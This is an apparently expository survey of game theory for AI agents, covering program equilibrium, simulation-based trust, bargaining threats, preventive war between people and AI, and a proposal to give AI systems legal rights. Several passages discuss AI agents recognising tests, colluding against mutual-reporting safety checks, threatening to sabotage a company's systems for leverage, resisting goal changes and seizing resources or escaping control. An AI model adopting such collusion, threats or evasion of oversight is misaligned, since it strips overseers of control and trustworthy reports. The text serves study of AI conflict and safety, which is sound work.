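A demand can also be conditional. A *conditional commitment* binds an agent to act in a way that depends on what another agent does or has committed to. DiGiovanni (2026) builds a model around such commitments in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflicts involving AI. Two agents, Alice and Bob, first choose the programs that will bargain for them. Once each knows which program the other has chosen, the programs demand shares of a resource. If the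 demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. Otherwise, each agent does what its program prescribes when bargaining fails, such as walking away or fighting.

In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts any share of at least 50% and fights if offered less. This is more flexible than a fixed demand, but if Bob's program has the same rule with a minimum of 60%, the two will still fight. Alice's program also takes everything from anyone who would give in, which gives Bob a reason to choose a stubborn program.

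Agents can also commit in stages. Alice might bind herself early to a general principle, such as treating both sides alike, and settle the details when she knows more. Before she does, Bob may try to commit to a high demand. Alice can respond by closing the channel that would tell her about it, because a demand that can't influence her isn't worth making. DiGiovanni admits that this is risky, since Bob might do the same. The model also leaves out reputation, doubtful commitments and private information.

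Private information can cause a fight even if nobody has made a rash commitment. Suppose one company sues another for 100, and a trial would cost each side 10. The plaintiff knows whether its evidence is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. The defendant knows only that the two are equally likely, and makes a single settlement offer. After trial costs, a strong plaintiff expects 70 from a trial and a weak one expects 20. Offering 70 would settle every case and cost the defendant 70. Offering 20 would settle only the weak cases, but the defendant's average cost, including trials, would be 55. So the defendant offers 20, and half the cases go to trial.

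A strong plaintiff could show its evidence and settle for 80, which would leave each side 10 better off than a trial would. But suppose seeing the evidence helps the defendant prepare, which cuts the plaintiff's chance of winning to 60%. The defendant can then offer only 50, so the plaintiff keeps the evidence to itself.

*Conditional disclosure* would solve this. The plaintiff's agent hands over the evidence only if the defendant's agent has verifiably bound itself to pay 80 if the evidence is strong and to delete it otherwise. A human lawyer can't promise to forget a document, but software might be able to prove that it has kept no copy. The method requires evidence that the other agent can check, such as a contract or a test result. An agent would have much more trouble proving how badly it wants something.

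### Making a clash less costly

Some clashes will happen anyway, so another approach is to limit the damage. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes the rules so that no principal is worse off, and some may be better off, however the agents would have played under the old rules. The principals don't have to predict what the agents will do or agree on who should give way. DiGiovanni counts such changes among the most promising ways to prevent harm from conflict between AI systems.

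Suppose two companies' agents negotiate with the payoffs of the crossing game, where "going" now means insisting on a demand. If both insist, a lawsuit costs each company 100. The companies then agree to replace the lawsuit with arbitration, which would cost each only 20. This makes insisting less dangerous, and if the agents take that into account, each insists with probability 1/5 instead of 1/21 in the symmetric equilibrium. Each company's average payoff falls from 4.76 to 4, so the cheaper procedure makes both worse off.

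To make the change safe, the companies also bind their agents to choose as they would if the lawsuit were still possible. The agents still clash in one case out of 441, but each clash costs 20 instead of 100. The average payoff rises to 4.94, and neither company is worse off in any single case.

| Rules for a clash | How often each agent insists | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit costing 100 each | 1 in 21 | 4.76 |
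| Arbitration costing 20, agents adapt | 1 in 5 | 4.00 |
| Arbitration costing 20, agents choose as before | 1 in 21 | 4.94 |

The result in the last row holds only if both companies keep the second half of the bargain. If one agent still insists only 1 time in 21, a rival that secretly takes the arbitrator into account can insist every time and earn 8.57 on average. Each company therefore needs proof of how the other's agent makes decisions, which is harder to get than proof of a deposit. The companies must also agree on this before choosing their agents. Otherwise, each will pick a more aggressive agent because clashes now do less harm. The agreement also doesn't settle which company should get the 10.

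A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to extortion. A company could train its agent to care exactly as much about the release of a worthless decoy file as about the release of its customer records. If a thief threatens to publish the decoy and then does, no customer suffers. This works only if the thief finds the decoy at least as attractive a target as the real records and the agent responds at least as strongly to threats against it. Otherwise, the thief will go after the real records.

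### Disarming step by step

Players can also make a game less dangerous by giving up moves. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe disarmament games, in which players take turns removing some of their own moves. Each checks that the other has done so before taking the next step.

Sometimes a single commitment by one agent is enough to make both much better off. In the Traveler's Dilemma from the last section, two agents undercut each other until both provided quality 0 and got 2 each. If the first agent visibly gives up every level except 7, the second does best to choose 6. The first then gets 6 and the second gets 10. The second agent has no reason to give up any levels itself, since choosing 7 would give it only 9.

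In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single large step would be a mistake. If one trader gave up defecting altogether, the other would send an empty box and the first would get 0. But suppose that the traders can place caps on their own probability of defecting. If they cooperate with probabilities c₁ and c₂, the first trader's average payoff is

1 + 3c₂ − c₁.

Each extra percentage point of cooperation lowers the payoff of the trader who offers it by 0.01 and raises the other's by 0.03. The traders could take turns halving their caps on defection. The first goes from 100% to 50%, the second does the same, then the first goes to 25%, and so on. A trader who stops avoids the losses from its own further cuts but misses the larger gains from the other's. After ten cuts each, both defect less than 0.1% of the time and get almost 3.

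Conitzer and Oesterheld report that disarmament can always lead to cooperation if players can give up particular random strategies as well as particular moves. If they can give up only moves, disarmament sometimes fails, and working out whether it will succeed is computationally hard in general.

The halving scheme, like cooperation in the repeated game, unravels if both traders know which cut is last. The traders also need to verify each other's caps. A single parcel, full or empty, is consistent with any cap above zero, so they would have to inspect the program that decides what to send.

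## What changes when agents can read, copy or simulate one another?

A trader who can inspect the other's program can check it for a cap on defection. The trader's own program can also read the other program and base its choice on what it finds. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds a theory on this possibility, starting from von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

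In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the others as input and chooses its player's action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game. The examples below use the two traders' payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the other.

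### Three programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest useful program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both traders submit it, both get 3. If only one does, the program defects and the other trader gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the traders meet only once and have no deposits or reputations to lose.

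Tennenholtz extended this to every finite game. A program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each trader can secure only 1, so equilibrium outcomes can be very uneven. For example, the first trader might always cooperate while the second cooperates half the time, which gives them 1.5 and 3.5. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes will occur, and two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

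The exact-copy program is also fragile. Caspar Oesterheld told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that an extra space is enough to break it, as is writing the same rule in a different order ("if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate"). Traders who talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is harder if the programs have other work to do. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems, each with code for its own causes.

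A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When two such programs meet, each seems to need a proof about the other's search before it can finish its own. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P were provable, each program would find a proof and cooperate, which would make P true. This implication can be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both programs find a proof and cooperate. This still works if the programs search only for proofs up to some length, as long as the limit is high enough.

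*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that doesn't rely on logical proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

Without the ε, two programs that simulate each other would never finish. Suppose ε is 1%. The first trader's program usually starts a simulation of the second's, which usually starts a simulation of the first's, and so on. At every level, the program has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating anything, which ends the chain. A chain contains 99 simulations on average, and only about one in 23,000 contains more than 1,000. The program at the bottom cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so two of these programs always cooperate with each other.

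A trader who submits a program that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. With ε at 1% that is 1.03, and it stays below 3 as long as ε is below 2/3. Cheating only some of the time doesn't pay either. A program that cooperates with probability p earns

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p,

which rises with p as long as ε is below 2/3. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here, a simulation takes the place of the previous round.

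| Opponent | Exact-copy program | Proof program | Simulating program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identical program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The same program with an extra space | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A program that always defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates with probability ε |
| A program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In the last row, the proof program and the simulating program cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, although defecting would raise their payoff to 4. A variant of the proof program defects in this case, because it cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector.

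*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the proof program and the simulating program cooperate with each other, even though they work quite differently. The exact-copy program doesn't cooperate with either. This is some evidence that the two newer programs are robust in a useful sense, but Oesterheld told Filan that nobody had formally defined robustness. For instance, it isn't obvious how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time.

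### Three or more players

With two opponents, the simulating program has to simulate both, and each of those simulations may start two more. If ε is 1%, each run starts 1.98 new ones on average, so the number of runs nearly doubles at each level. The process then finishes only about 1% of the time.

Simulating one opponent at random keeps the chain of simulations short but can leave a program unable to identify whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example. Players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 to every player, including themselves, and taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, or move 3 from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6.

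If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11. Player 1 can reduce that to 8 by not contributing, but 8 is still more than 6, so player 3 must also stop contributing to bring player 2's payoff down to 5. Suppose player 1's program simulates only player 3 and sees it defect. Player 1 can't tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2, so it may punish player 3 for enforcing the rules.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game come before the real decision. A program simulates everyone in each earlier round by passing on the list with some numbers removed from the front. It can then identify who defected first, and the simulations always end. With shared random numbers, simulation can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than their floor.

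Without them, a similar program still works in games like this one, where each player's choice changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount. But Cooper and colleagues prove that in some other games, no program based on simulation can reach every outcome that exact copies can. Which outcomes simulation-based programs can reach is an open question.

### Testing an agent before trusting it

Often only one side can simulate the other, as when a customer tries out an agent before relying on it. Economists study the underlying problem with the *trust game*. A sender has 10 and can give it to a receiver. The money triples, so the receiver gets 30 and can return 15, leaving each with 15. But a receiver who cares only about money keeps all 30. A sender who expects this keeps the 10.

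Suppose the receiver is a program, and the sender can run it in a simulation first and hand over the money only if it returns 15. Conitzer and Oesterheld look at this from the receiver's side. It has just received 30 and doesn't know whether it is in the real game or the simulation. Let s be the probability that it is in the simulation. In that case, returning 15 persuades the sender to go ahead, which leaves the real receiver with 15 instead of nothing. In the real game, returning 15 simply costs 15. Returning the money is therefore the better choice if

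15s > 15(1 − s),

that is, if s is above one half. This assumes that the real receiver will return 15 too, as the same program in the same position presumably would. If the real receiver kept everything, passing the test would be worth 30 and the threshold would fall to one third.

It is hard to say what probability, s, the receiver should assign to being in a simulation. Suppose the sender runs one simulation in half of all games and otherwise trusts blindly. If the receiver always returns the money, two games contain three decisions on average, one of them simulated, which suggests that s is one third. Some philosophers object that the receiver learns nothing from finding itself making a decision, so it should still think it 50% likely that the sender ran a simulation at all, and 25% likely that it is in one. This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers have not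 settled.

The receiver's owner can avoid the question by choosing a program in advance. If the sender simulates with probability m, a program that returns the money earns 15 every time, while one that keeps it earns 30 × (1 − m) on average. If m is above one half, the owner should choose the program that returns the money.

Simulation usually costs something, so a player deciding whether to trust another will be tempted to skip it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this problem with an example. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. Bobble shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find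 out what the assistant would do.

In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble makes the assistant defect 7% of the time. Alice pays for the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts the assistant without checking. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Alice expects $16,250 whether or not she simulates. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and averages the same by defecting, which earns $150,000 the one time in six that Alice doesn't simulate.

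If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still run it five times out of six, because that frequency keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The lower cost would instead reduce how often Bobble defects, to 1% of the time. Above $20,000, simulating isn't worth it and the deal falls through. At any positive price, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble nearly always defects and Alice walks away without simulating.

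Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of trust games. But when one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. Simulation can also give the simulated player the advantage of moving first, since the simulator will respond to whatever it sees. If cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private, simulation can leave both worse off.

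These results assume that the AI can't recognise the simulation or can't act on that knowledge. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and ran the engine more cleanly. Some language models also suspect when they are being tested. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers the extreme case, where each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. The paper proves that if neither player randomises over programs, the program game's only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so the traders would again send empty boxes.

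### Playing against a copy

A popular AI agent may often deal with a copy of itself working for someone else, whereas people rarely face an opponent who thinks exactly as they do. Should two copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if neither can read the other's decision?

An agent following *evidential decision theory* treats its own choice as evidence about the outcome and picks the action with the highest expected payoff given that evidence. If the copies choose the same action with probability q, the agent expects 3q from cooperating and q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q from defecting. It should therefore cooperate if q is above two thirds, as it is for near-perfect copies.

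Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an action only by what it causes. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, however closely the two match. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other copy does, so by this reasoning the agent should defect. Robert Nozick drew attention to this kind of conflict in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about it. Evidential theorists can point out that copies who follow their theory get 3 each, while copies who follow causal decision theory get 1 each. Causal theorists can reply that an agent whose copy cooperated would have got 4 instead of 3 by defecting.

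Conitzer and Oesterheld find little guidance in this literature on how to build either kind of agent. They cite work in which one common learning method behaved more like causal decision theory, and other work on methods that lead to evidential behaviour. Sharing code is not enough to make two agents behave in either way.

The exact-copy program avoids the dispute. The traders choose their programs separately, but each program reads the other, so each trader's choice affects what the other's program does. A causal reasoner who expects the other trader to submit the exact-copy program should therefore submit it too. The theories disagree when the agent itself does the reasoning and decides too late for the copy to read its decision.

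### Language models as readers

Before language models, programs were poor at reading each other. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), programs in a 2013 tournament received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. In a later contest that Filan entered, many programs searched the opponent's text for a phrase that promised cooperation, though a program could contain the phrase and still defect.

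*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models do better. The researchers took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge.

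These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the task is easier than a real program game, because predicting how a program treats an unconditional cooperator doesn't require working out how it will react to being read.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs read each other and played ten rounds. The agents could study the opponent's latest code before writing their next version. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it benefited them.

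The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't score much better than the agents they played against. This was true both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid, where models have fewer textbook strategies to copy. This is possibly because it is hard to hide a trick from an opponent that can read the code. The experiments used only one model and ten runs per pairing, so the result may not hold for stronger programmers.

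Glass wrote strategies in plain English instead of code. In his game, a "dictator" reads the recipient's strategy and either splits 60 equally or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass wrote nine strategies and had each one play all nine, including itself, in both roles.

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Total score |
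|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who are generous to takers | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The four strategies missing from the table all share conditionally and scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Conditional cooperation therefore beat both unconditional kindness and unconditional greed. The payoffs made this easier, because Glass assumed that extra money is worth less to a player who already has a lot, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five.

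Mirror's rule is circular in the same way as the proof program. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule, and the judge chose sharing. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so different models seem to interpret such texts in much the same way.

Players cannot lie in this game, because the judge carries out whatever the document prescribes. A real agent, though, may not follow its published policy.

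### When cooperation is collusion

The traders' customers would presumably be glad if the traders cooperated. But some safety methods depend on AI systems checking each other, such as having one report another's misbehaviour. If each system has an incentive to report the other, but both do better when neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating means colluding against the people who rely on the reports.

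Duclaux and colleagues study how much information two programs need about each other for this to happen. They use eight programs, including the proof program, a few that simulate, and two that always take the same action. Each program receives a signal that narrows down which of the eight it is facing, rather than the opponent's text. The signal's transparency ranges from 0, where it reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. The programs' caution, which is how sure they must be that the opponent is one they would cooperate with, also varies between trials.

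Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became an equilibrium at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful programs spread, and every population reached full cooperation at transparencies of 0.48 or higher. With caution at 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.14, or to 0.07 if the signals were based on the programs' code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

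An overseer might therefore prevent collusion by limiting what agents can find out about each other. The exact thresholds deserve less weight, because they come from eight toy programs. A few outcomes also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of proofs. If that assumption is false, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues expect language models to show the same pattern, but they didn't test any.

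### Can anyone read a trained network?

Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a large neural network the way a programmer reads code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main obstacle to program equilibrium between learning agents. Feeding one network's numbers into another would take too much computation, and it is unclear what the second network could learn from them. This problem affects each of the three programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma differently.

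The proof program is the least practical. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Proof search is impractical even for small programs. Duclaux and colleagues found that running the proof searches for their eight programs would have taken too long, so they worked out how the programs would behave by proving theorems about them, in about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics.

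The exact-copy test works on any file, even one whose contents are hard to interpret, so two agents can quickly compare hashes of their networks. But agents that work for different people have different instructions, so the test will fail if it includes them. If it covers only the networks, a match is weak evidence of how the other agent will act, because the same network can be instructed to cooperate or to cheat.

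Simulating an agent requires running its network but not understanding it. The simulator needs access to the model and to everything the agent will see when it decides, including its instructions and its memory of earlier dealings. Owners have good reasons to withhold some of this information, such as the highest price they would pay. A capable model may also respond to small details that the simulation gets wrong.

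Another approach is to have the network write a short program that makes the decision. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents worked this way. Lin and colleagues' agents also rewrote their code in response to each other's, and learned to coordinate in several simple games and in a grid world where they had to gather food together. However, the guarantee covers only the short program. If the network can replace it after the other side has read it, the traders still need a commitment device. It would also be hard to write a page of code that could negotiate a supply contract, though a page is enough to play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

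Cooper and colleagues also suggest treating prompts as the programs and a language model as their interpreter. Two owners who use the same public model could show each other their agents' full instructions, and each agent could then read the other's instructions or simulate the other agent. Each owner would still need proof that the other's agent is using the instructions shown, which attested hardware might provide. They would also need evidence that the model follows such instructions when ignoring them would earn real money.

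## How does the power to change the world alter bargaining?

Agents that can read each other's instructions still have to agree on who gets what. An agent's share depends largely on what it could do if the talks failed, and an agent that can act in the world has far more options than a contained model.

Suppose a company and an AI agent can earn 100 together, but only if they first agree how to split it. What each would get without a deal is the *disagreement point*. The Nash bargaining solution, proposed in 1950 and used as a standard of fairness, is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point. If both would get nothing without a deal and the agent gets x, the product is x(100 − x), which is highest when each gets 50.

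Now suppose the agent could earn 40 by working for someone else. The product becomes (x − 40)(100 − x), which is highest when the agent gets 70 and the company gets 30. The agent receives the 40 it could earn elsewhere, and the two sides split the remaining 60 equally. The agent gets 70 as long as it could take the other job, even if it never does.

### Choosing a threat

In 1953 Nash extended the model by letting the parties choose the disagreement point. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and they then split the money by the same rule. The agent's share is 50 plus half the difference between its disagreement payoff and the company's. A threat therefore increases a side's share if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it.

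| What the agent will do if talks fail | Payoffs without a deal (agent, company) | Split of the 100 (agent, company) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Work for someone else | 40, 0 | 70, 30 |
| Wreck the company's booking system | −10, −60 | 75, 25 |

A contained model can refuse to answer, which roughly corresponds to the top row. An agent that can find its own customers also has the option in the middle row, and one with access to the company's computers has all three options. Carrying out the sabotage would leave the agent 50 worse off than taking the other job, yet threatening it brings in 5 more. Extra moves can't weaken the agent in this model, because only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs matters, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and an agent can ignore any move that doesn't help.

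The company may have threats too. Suppose it can delete the agent's stored work, which would lower the agent's payoff by 50 and leave the company's unchanged. If each side makes its worst threat, the split returns to 50 each, as it was when neither could make threats, but both would now end up at −60 if the talks broke down.

When more than two parties bargain, groups can make joint threats. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* models bargaining in which every possible group chooses a joint threat before a settlement. Its solution is closely related to the Shapley value, which gives each player a share based on the average value they add to the groups they might join. Copies of one agent that work for many companies could be a powerful group by this measure.

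Nash's model assumes that threats are binding, because an agent free to choose would take the other job and leave the booking system alone. It also assumes that the parties always reach a deal, so nobody has to carry out a threat. In DiGiovanni's model, talks can fail because the agents misjudge each other. His examples of bargaining topics include payment for an AI's labour and promises not to sabotage alignment work.

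### When one side is getting stronger

Two sides may fail to make a deal that both would prefer, even if neither has misjudged the situation. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. One of his answers was that they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement, and this is most dangerous when power is shifting.

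In a simple example, an AI system and the people who now control it have a prize of 1 to divide in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes that period's prize and any later one, and the fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The AI would win a fight with probability 0.1 in the first period and 0.7 in the second.

If people fight today, they can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. If they wait, they can get at most the whole prize of 1 today. Tomorrow the AI could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, so it will accept no less than 0.6, and people will get at most 0.4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, which is less than 1.7, so people fight today.

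The AI can expect only 0.1 from a fight today. Both sides would do better if people kept all of today's prize and the AI took just 0.2 tomorrow, since people would then get 1.8 and the AI 0.2. But tomorrow the AI will be able to get 0.6, and it has no way to commit today to taking less, so people attack it before it becomes stronger.

If the AI's chance of winning rises only to 0.3, the AI can expect 0.2 from a fight tomorrow. Waiting is then worth up to 1.8 to people, and peace holds. Peace fails if the chance rises above 0.4.

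Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down: the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total loss the two sides avoid by not fighting. The surplus here is 0.2. What the AI can secure grows by 0.5 in the violent case, from 0.1 to 0.6, which meets the condition, and by 0.1 in the peaceful case, which does not. When fighting would do less damage, the surplus is smaller, so a smaller shift in power is enough to start a fight.

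Powell shows that the advantage of striking first can cause war in the same way, since a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Suppose two equal sides are dividing 100, a fight destroys 20, and whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Attacking first is worth 0.65 × 80 = 52, and no division gives both sides at least 52, so at least one side always gains by attacking. If the first attacker wins only 60% of the time, attacking is worth 48, and neither side gains by attacking if they split the 100 evenly.

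Concessions can also shift power. An agent that receives more computing power today may be able to demand more tomorrow. Fearon found that this need not lead to war if each concession changes the balance only slightly, because the weakening side can go on conceding. Powell shows that peace can fail if a concession shifts power suddenly, as when it includes a mountain pass. By his formula, if a fight destroys a fifth of the value, war is certain only if the chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points. A few more processors would hardly shift the odds that much, but administrative control of a country's power grid might.

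Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, however, describes work by Debs and Monteiro on states that choose whether to build up their forces. If rivals can see the build-up, the threat of attack deters it, so war requires some uncertainty about what the other side is doing.

That uncertainty is easy to find with AI. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and interpreting how they work. He also expects rapid, discontinuous increases in their abilities, the kind of jump that worries Powell. And an AI system's developer, rather than the system itself, may choose to make it stronger for commercial reasons, which no threat against the AI would change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to states, one of which might attack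 a rival about to develop superintelligence.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose making peace worth more than any fight. They argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over damage done to them, as corporations can. Their argument is about systems of roughly human ability that plan strategically and have aims that conflict with their owners'.

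Under current law, an AI agent is its owner's property. The owner gains by replacing it with a more obedient one, and the state would help the owner if the AI resisted. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing.

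A contract not to attack fails because no court would survive an attack to enforce it. Threats of punishment don't work either, since the AI already expects its owner to delete it.

A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find it fragile. In their example, people make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from mutual attack, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI from attacking. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so no version of the right would work. The right also takes something from people every day it is in force, which gives the AI reason to doubt that it will last.

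Both parties gain from a contract. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and if either side broke the deal, an ordinary court could award damages. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 a side could gain by attacking. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from an attack.

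Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from people, who can't copy themselves or rewrite their own minds as AI agents might.

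### Would the peace hold?

The argument assumes that AI systems want something enough to trade for it. Salib and Goldstein point to tests in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, but the evidence that language models have stable preferences is mixed (discussed earlier under who counts as a player). A model whose aims vary with its instructions would be a poor partner in a long series of contracts, but would also be less likely to plan a takeover. The proposal therefore matters most for systems with stable preferences, which may or may not be developed.

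It also treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. That may be reasonable for a million copies of a system that share the same goal, but it is harder to defend for people, because a company that shuts down a useful AI keeps the savings while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. Salib and Goldstein see this as a reason to change the law, which can coordinate many people at once.

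The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting, though future gains may count for less or never arrive. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would, in general, simply mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If there is a 0.1% chance before each new trade that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason, endless trade is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that the future has to be very secure for many small gains to outweigh one large one.

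Neither side is bound to keep trading, since a legislature can repeal the AI's rights and the AI can break the law. Salib and Goldstein reply that both will keep to the arrangement because it serves their interests, but they acknowledge that the new game is a *stag hunt*, in which each side does best to trade if the other trades and to attack if the other attacks. How much the two sides must trust each other depends on how much trade is worth.

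| Trades expected | Value of trade to each side | How sure each must be that the other won't attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 17% |

So when trade has only just become better than attack, even slight suspicion is enough to cause a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People could force the systems to work at that stage, so giving up that option would be a sacrifice and would show that they meant it. An early grant would also let both sides build a track record. A grant made only once people were afraid would be less convincing.

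Shifting power makes bargaining harder. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the problem of the rising side because it creates new value rather than moving it from one side to the other. In the two-period example, whether trade avoids the problem depends on how much value it creates. Suppose trade raises each period's prize from 1 to 1 + G as long as nobody fights. If people receive all the gains from trade, waiting is worth 1.4 + 2G to them, which exceeds the 1.7 from fighting now only if G is above 0.15. If they receive half the gains, G has to be above 0.3.

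Property can speed up the shift in power, since an AI can spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to an AI's rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight. An AI with property could pay penalties for violating these duties. Because many violations would do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how far the violation helped the AI escape control.

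The usual argument that an AI much stronger than people could still gain from trading with them is comparative advantage. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she hires an accountant for $300 because she could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers.

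However, an AI that can copy itself has plenty of time and is more likely to be short of computer chips or energy. People remain useful if chips are scarce, because they don't need AI chips to live. But if energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for it by staying alive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize all of it.

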